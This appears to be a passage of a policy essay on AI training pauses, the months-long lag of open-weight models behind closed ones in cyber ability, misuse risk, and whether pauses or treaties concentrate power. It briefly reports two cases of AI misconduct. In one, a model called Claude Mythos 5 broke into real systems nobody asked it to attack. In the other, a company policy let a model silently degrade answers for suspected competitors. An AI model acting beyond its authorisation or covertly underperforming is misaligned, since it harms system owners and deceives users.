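The UK's AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month gap in cyber ability partly on 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the tasks included finding software flaws, breaking into websites and cryptography. In AISI's other tests, models had to work on their own in simulated networks. Using Epoch AI's own index of cyber ability, its *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months in October 2026 for GLM-5.3, a newer open model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

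Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months in general ability between January and May 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The choice of test may explain much of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* finds a gap across 17 benchmarks of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the smaller figures probably understate the gap.

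A short lag between closed and open models is reassuring to someone with Pope's worries, because centralization depends on relative ability. Misuse depends more on what a model can do in absolute terms. If a certain level of skill is enough to shut down a hospital, an open model that reaches it is dangerous even if closed models have moved far ahead. The lag is then roughly the time defenders have between the first closed model with that skill and the first open one.

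In July 2026, evaluators had much less time than that to examine Kimi K3 before its weights came out. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the most recent frontier models with strong cyber skills. If the result had been alarming, UK AISI and CAISI would have had at most eleven days to persuade the company to wait.

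### What attackers gain

A benchmark measures what a model can do, not how much it helps an attacker. To measure that help, researchers would have to give similar people the same task, some with the model and some without, and compare the results.

In cybersecurity, there is at least evidence from outside the laboratory. In the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 broke into real systems that nobody had asked it to attack. An attacker with a model like that would not need much skill. Mythos 5 is closed, but if the measured lags hold, an open model could have similar abilities within a year or so. AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict how future open models will perform.

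The evidence in biology is less direct. *Superintelligence Strategy* reports that some leading systems without safeguards already beat experts on many virology benchmarks. But a terrorist also has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire skills that people mostly learn by practice. In the comments on the Meta protest in 2023, Gerald Monroe doubted that a model trained on text could teach laboratory work that depends on sight, smell and touch. Narayanan and Kapoor make much the same point and would try to stop attackers at these practical steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The case for restricting open models depends most on biological attacks, where the possible harm is greatest but the evidence that AI helps is weaker than in cybersecurity.

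Records of actual misuse do not show whether open or closed models are worse. Anthropic has reported many cases involving its own closed models, so keeping weights private does not prevent misuse. In the protest notice in insideHPC, Peter Park, an AI safety researcher at MIT, said that people were already using widely released models for non-consensual pornography and hateful content, but he gave no figures. Comparing known cases would make closed models look worse simply because their developers can see how people use them.

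Defenders use the same models, and a delay before open release helps them only if they can act during it. A browser maker can use AI to find a flaw and send users a fix within days. A water plant may learn of a flaw just as quickly but be unable to fix it because the company that wrote its control software has gone out of business. Four or even ten months of warning would not help that plant much unless someone paid to replace the system.

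## Whether a pause concentrates power or spreads it

A pause in training would give defenders more time to fix such systems. It would also change which developers are ahead, and Pope made three predictions about how.

Pope wrote that a pause affecting all the leading labs equally would "very likely" reduce centralization, because other developers could catch up. A pause affecting only half of them would probably increase it, because the other half would pull further ahead. He also tentatively guessed that slower hardware progress would reduce centralization, since large organisations would gain less from their greater access to compute.

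Pope thought that AI regulation might reduce centralization on average. People who say he expected a pause to centralize power repeat his second prediction and leave out this one. He reasoned that progress might shift towards countries far from building dangerous AI, because they have less reason to be strict and polling suggested that their citizens were more optimistic about the technology. He made an exception for China, which was optimistic about AI, ahead of most Western countries and already authoritarian.

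The anonymous lab researcher who argued for conditional pauses wrote short replies to the other posts in the debate, and could not tell whether Pope was recommending against pauses. If he was, the researcher probably disagreed, because the other effects of a pause seemed much more important. This objection is about priorities and does not address whether Pope's predictions are correct.

### An example with three labs

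In this invented example, labs A and B have each made 24 months of progress, and lab C has made 12. A lab that is free to train makes one more month of progress each month. The table shows each lab's position six months later.

| Who stops for six months | A | B | C | Government lab | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 30 | 18 | none | C is 12 months behind |
| A and B | 24 | 24 | 18 | none | C is 6 months behind |
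| A only | 24 | 30 | 18 | none | B leads A by 6 months and C by 12 |
| A, B and C | 24 | 24 | 12 | none | C is 12 months behind |
| A, B and C, but not a government lab that starts at month 24 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 30 | The government leads A and B by 6 months and C by 18 |

Pausing A and B halves C's disadvantage, as Pope predicted. Pausing only A leaves C as far behind the leader as before, but with one leader instead of two. If everyone pauses, the gaps stay the same. Pope's favourable prediction therefore depends on someone being free to keep training, and a pause with no exceptions would at best preserve existing centralization.

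If a pause instead sets a threshold at the leaders' level, C can train until it reaches month 24 and must then stop too, so after a year all three labs are equal. The researcher's conditional pause would work much the same way if every lab had to stop at the same test result.

The leaders could regain their lead afterwards. Suppose A and B keep buying chips during their six-month pause, and the extra chips let them make two months of progress per month for the first six months after it ends. They go from month 24 to month 36 while C goes from 18 to 24, so C is 12 months behind again. Slower hardware progress would weaken this effect, which supports Pope's third prediction. But he was right to call that prediction a guess, because newcomers also depend on chips getting cheaper, and slower progress could keep some of them out altogether.

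C's pace might also change. It could slow if C had been learning from the leaders' work, or speed up if their researchers joined it.

### Catching up as a cost

Most real gaps in 2026 are shorter than C's. If the best open models are four to ten months behind, a six-month pause that stopped only the closed developers could let some of their competitors nearly catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years.

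Developers with much less compute would take longer to catch up with a paused leader. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* uses an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, someone with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and someone with a hundredth in about four and a half. The halving time could be anywhere from five to 14 months, and Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly if a pause leaves less compute for experiments.

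Many people who want to slow AI accept that others would catch up, and they see this as a drawback. Stein-Perlman, who preferred to have few leading labs, wrote in a Forum comment that he was concerned about slowing DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023 because they had only a small lead over companies such as Meta and Inflection. The person he was answering worried less because the three labs seemed so far ahead.

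PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a global pause, raises the same concern in *Mitigating pause failures*, which concedes that a pause might let many less careful companies catch up. The group replies that this would be a fair objection to a pause of fixed length, but it wants a pause that lasts until developers can prove AI safe. Companies that had caught up would then have no unsafe systems to race towards.

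This works only if the pause lasts. If a government pulled out after three years, the less careful companies would have caught up and nobody would have the proof. PauseAI warns that a pause in one country could be worse than none, because it might let worse actors reach human-level AI first. Yet PauseAI (2024) urges individual countries, especially the United States, to pause now. It also calls for a global pause, arguing that no country will hold back for long on its own.

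PauseAI does not propose putting AI development into a single organisation. It grants that one central project would be easier to control, but fears that the project would be a single point of failure, vulnerable to human greed and stupidity. PauseAI would leave countries to discuss any joint project once a pause had ended the race.

### Who would enforce it

Even a pause that left every lab where it was would need someone to enforce it, and the enforcer might become more powerful than any lab. Belrose opposed a global pause partly for this reason.

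In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date. Governments have extended temporary bans before. For example, after the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants.

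A long ban gets harder to enforce each year. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so if a ban made chips about ten times as expensive, hardware progress could cancel the increase within a decade. Algorithms improve through small experiments and published papers, and governments could stop that only by policing what people write. Any country that broke the ban might also become immensely rich. Barnett points out that governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, where the rewards for defecting are much smaller. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he calls this uncertain and does not accuse the pause's supporters of wanting one.

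Alexander, in *Pause For Thought*, thought it "silly to worry about world dictatorships here". He argued that global treaties usually fail because countries don't sign them or they don't work, citing the Kyoto climate treaty. Many people dislike AI enough to support a ban, but he expected them to stop once the ban interfered with their laptops. Manheim likewise noted that no treaty so far had led to global tyranny.

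Barnett and Alexander disagree less than they seem to. Barnett claims that a very long pause will either fail or become oppressive, and Alexander expects it to fail. If Alexander is right, the risk of tyranny is a poor objection to trying a pause, but nobody should count on a pause lasting decades.

The anonymous lab researcher also replied to Barnett that a police state would be necessary only if research and hardware kept improving, and that governments could ban those improvements too, which seemed much easier than policing the world. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks a committed government could enforce such bans fairly well at home. He thinks checking for secret research in a rival country is much harder, because a few people with hidden chips are less conspicuous than a data centre, and he calls the surveillance needed for high confidence "extremely scary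 in itself". He guesses that a large coalition could hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, even if it could not stop all research. The case against enforcement is therefore much stronger for a thirty-year pause than for a three-year one.

### A treaty run by two governments

Scher and colleagues' draft is a hard test of whether a pause concentrates power, because the halt they want could last for decades. They would ban anyone from training a new model with more than 10^24 computing operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required. Smaller runs above 10^22 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side could refuse.

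Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a declared facility with continuous monitoring. Companies could still own the chips and run existing models on them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and almost no private individual has that much hardware, so the rule would barely affect the laptop owners Alexander mentions.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty restricts research so that it can leave ordinary computers alone. They estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, so if research continued, consumer machines would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor those machines and think it would be wrong to try. Governments would instead monitor researchers by interviewing them, tracking where former AI researchers work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher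 and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. This monitoring is far milder than a global police state, but it involves some of the policing of ideas that Barnett predicted, and it would start at once.

The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's governing council. Each could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body, which would have to share all its information with both. Because neither could run the system alone, the arrangement protects against a single world ruler, but it gives everyone else much less protection. Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips, and members would need the council's unanimous approval to buy the machines that make them.

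No government would have an exempt lab like the one in the table. The technical body could authorise larger training runs for safety tests, self-driving cars, medicine and other work its director considered safe, subject to the same vetoes. It could also give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Scher and colleagues would still require checks there, but a state that evaded them could gain a lead while others observed the pause.

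The treaty could also protect existing leaders. Many companies already have models trained with more than 10^24 operations and could keep selling them, while a newcomer could not use as much compute to train a competitor. Published models would reduce this advantage, because people could keep using their copies. The council could also cap annual AI chip production, which would make it harder to stockpile chips for a race after the treaty ended.

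The conditions for resuming are negotiable. Scher and colleagues suggest several years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored project to develop AI. World leaders could also require a solution to the concentration of power. But the United States and China would both have to agree to raise the training limit, and either might refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

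The draft acknowledges that governments could abuse its controls, but argues that the present course is worse because a private company will probably build superintelligence first and perhaps one to ten people will control it. This is a strong argument against doing nothing, but it does not show that the treaty is safer than milder restraints.

Carlsmith explains why an international system tends to centralize more than a national one. The US Federal Aviation Administration can certify aircraft without building any, and a national AI regulator could judge models it does not own. Rival governments have no neutral body they would trust to do this. To show that its next model was safe, the United States might have to reveal its methods to officials who could pass them to China. The two countries could share their secrets, run a single project together or stop altogether. Or one country could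 become strong enough to impose its rules on the other, which is the outcome that worries Carlsmith most.

### Who gives permission

Pope's main warning about regulation was about the power to approve. He asked readers to imagine that, when the internet's predecessor ARPANET was new, the government had gained the power to stop any computer from communicating with any other. That power might have seemed minor at the time, but it would later have become a dangerous tool of censorship.

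Pope feared something similar from a panel that had to approve every new use of AI and could refuse because it found the purpose inappropriate or disliked the effect on jobs. Political factions would fight to control such a panel. It would also have a strong incentive never to accept that anyone had solved the alignment problem, because its importance would depend on the problem remaining unsolved. He wanted any panel to decide only on narrowly defined safety concerns, measured as objectively as possible.

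PauseAI's demand for proof of safety would be hard to reconcile with this. Barnett doubts that anyone could prove a new AI system safe within decades, so officials who wanted to keep the pause could always call the evidence insufficient. Carlsmith also rejects very high fixed standards, because a pause has downsides that regulators should keep weighing.

Most of the policies Pope suggested could apply with or without a pause:

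- People would have a right to refuse simulation, to prevent the kind of manipulation in which an attacker practises on a model of the victim.
- Governments could not use AI for mass censorship or control, and free countries would oppose its use for this abroad.
- No one could use AI regulation for ideological or political ends, and there would be oversight and a way to appeal.
- A dedicated office would advise on how policies could protect individual autonomy.
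- There would be no extreme and lasting gap between the public's AI and that of the powerful.

The last of these is closest to the complaints of 2026. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to a "permissioned frontier", where a few private companies decide who may work with the most advanced AI. Training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars, and the universities behind many of the original breakthroughs essentially cannot get access to the best systems. He takes seriously the dangers of cyberattacks and biological weapons that lead people to restrict access, but he thinks those people have hardly examined the danger of letting a few companies decide.

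His example is a policy that allowed Anthropic to silently make some of its model's answers worse if a user seemed to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers criticised it. Building a competing AI is very different from building a weapon, and users cannot appeal a decision they do not know about. Pope wanted governments to be subject to oversight and appeals, but this case suggests that companies should be too.

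Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, makes a related complaint in *All Watched Over*. He is wary of plans in which the "good guys" must win first and share power later. He writes that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms. In the McCarthy period, for example, there were in fact many Soviet spies. He wants safeguards, but also wants people to test how large each risk is and how well the safeguards work.

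A regulator could reduce the power that Konwinski and Barak worry about. Carlsmith would ban the next dangerous step in AI development until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards. The company that profits from the decision would then no longer make it. If the regulator also had to give reasons and hear appeals, the arrangement would be close to what Pope recommended.

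A pause on training would not by itself give anyone better access. Lab A could stop at month 24 and keep its best model for its own staff and a few chosen customers, while the public used something a year older. Konwinski would rather build a research commons, funded by public and charitable money, with enough compute to work at the frontier, though he admits it could not match the largest companies' budgets. If a pause set its threshold at the leaders' level, the commons could catch up while the leaders waited. Under the draft treaty's limit, the commons could normally spend only about $1 million on compute for a new model, at Barnett's 2023 prices, while the companies kept the much larger models they already had.
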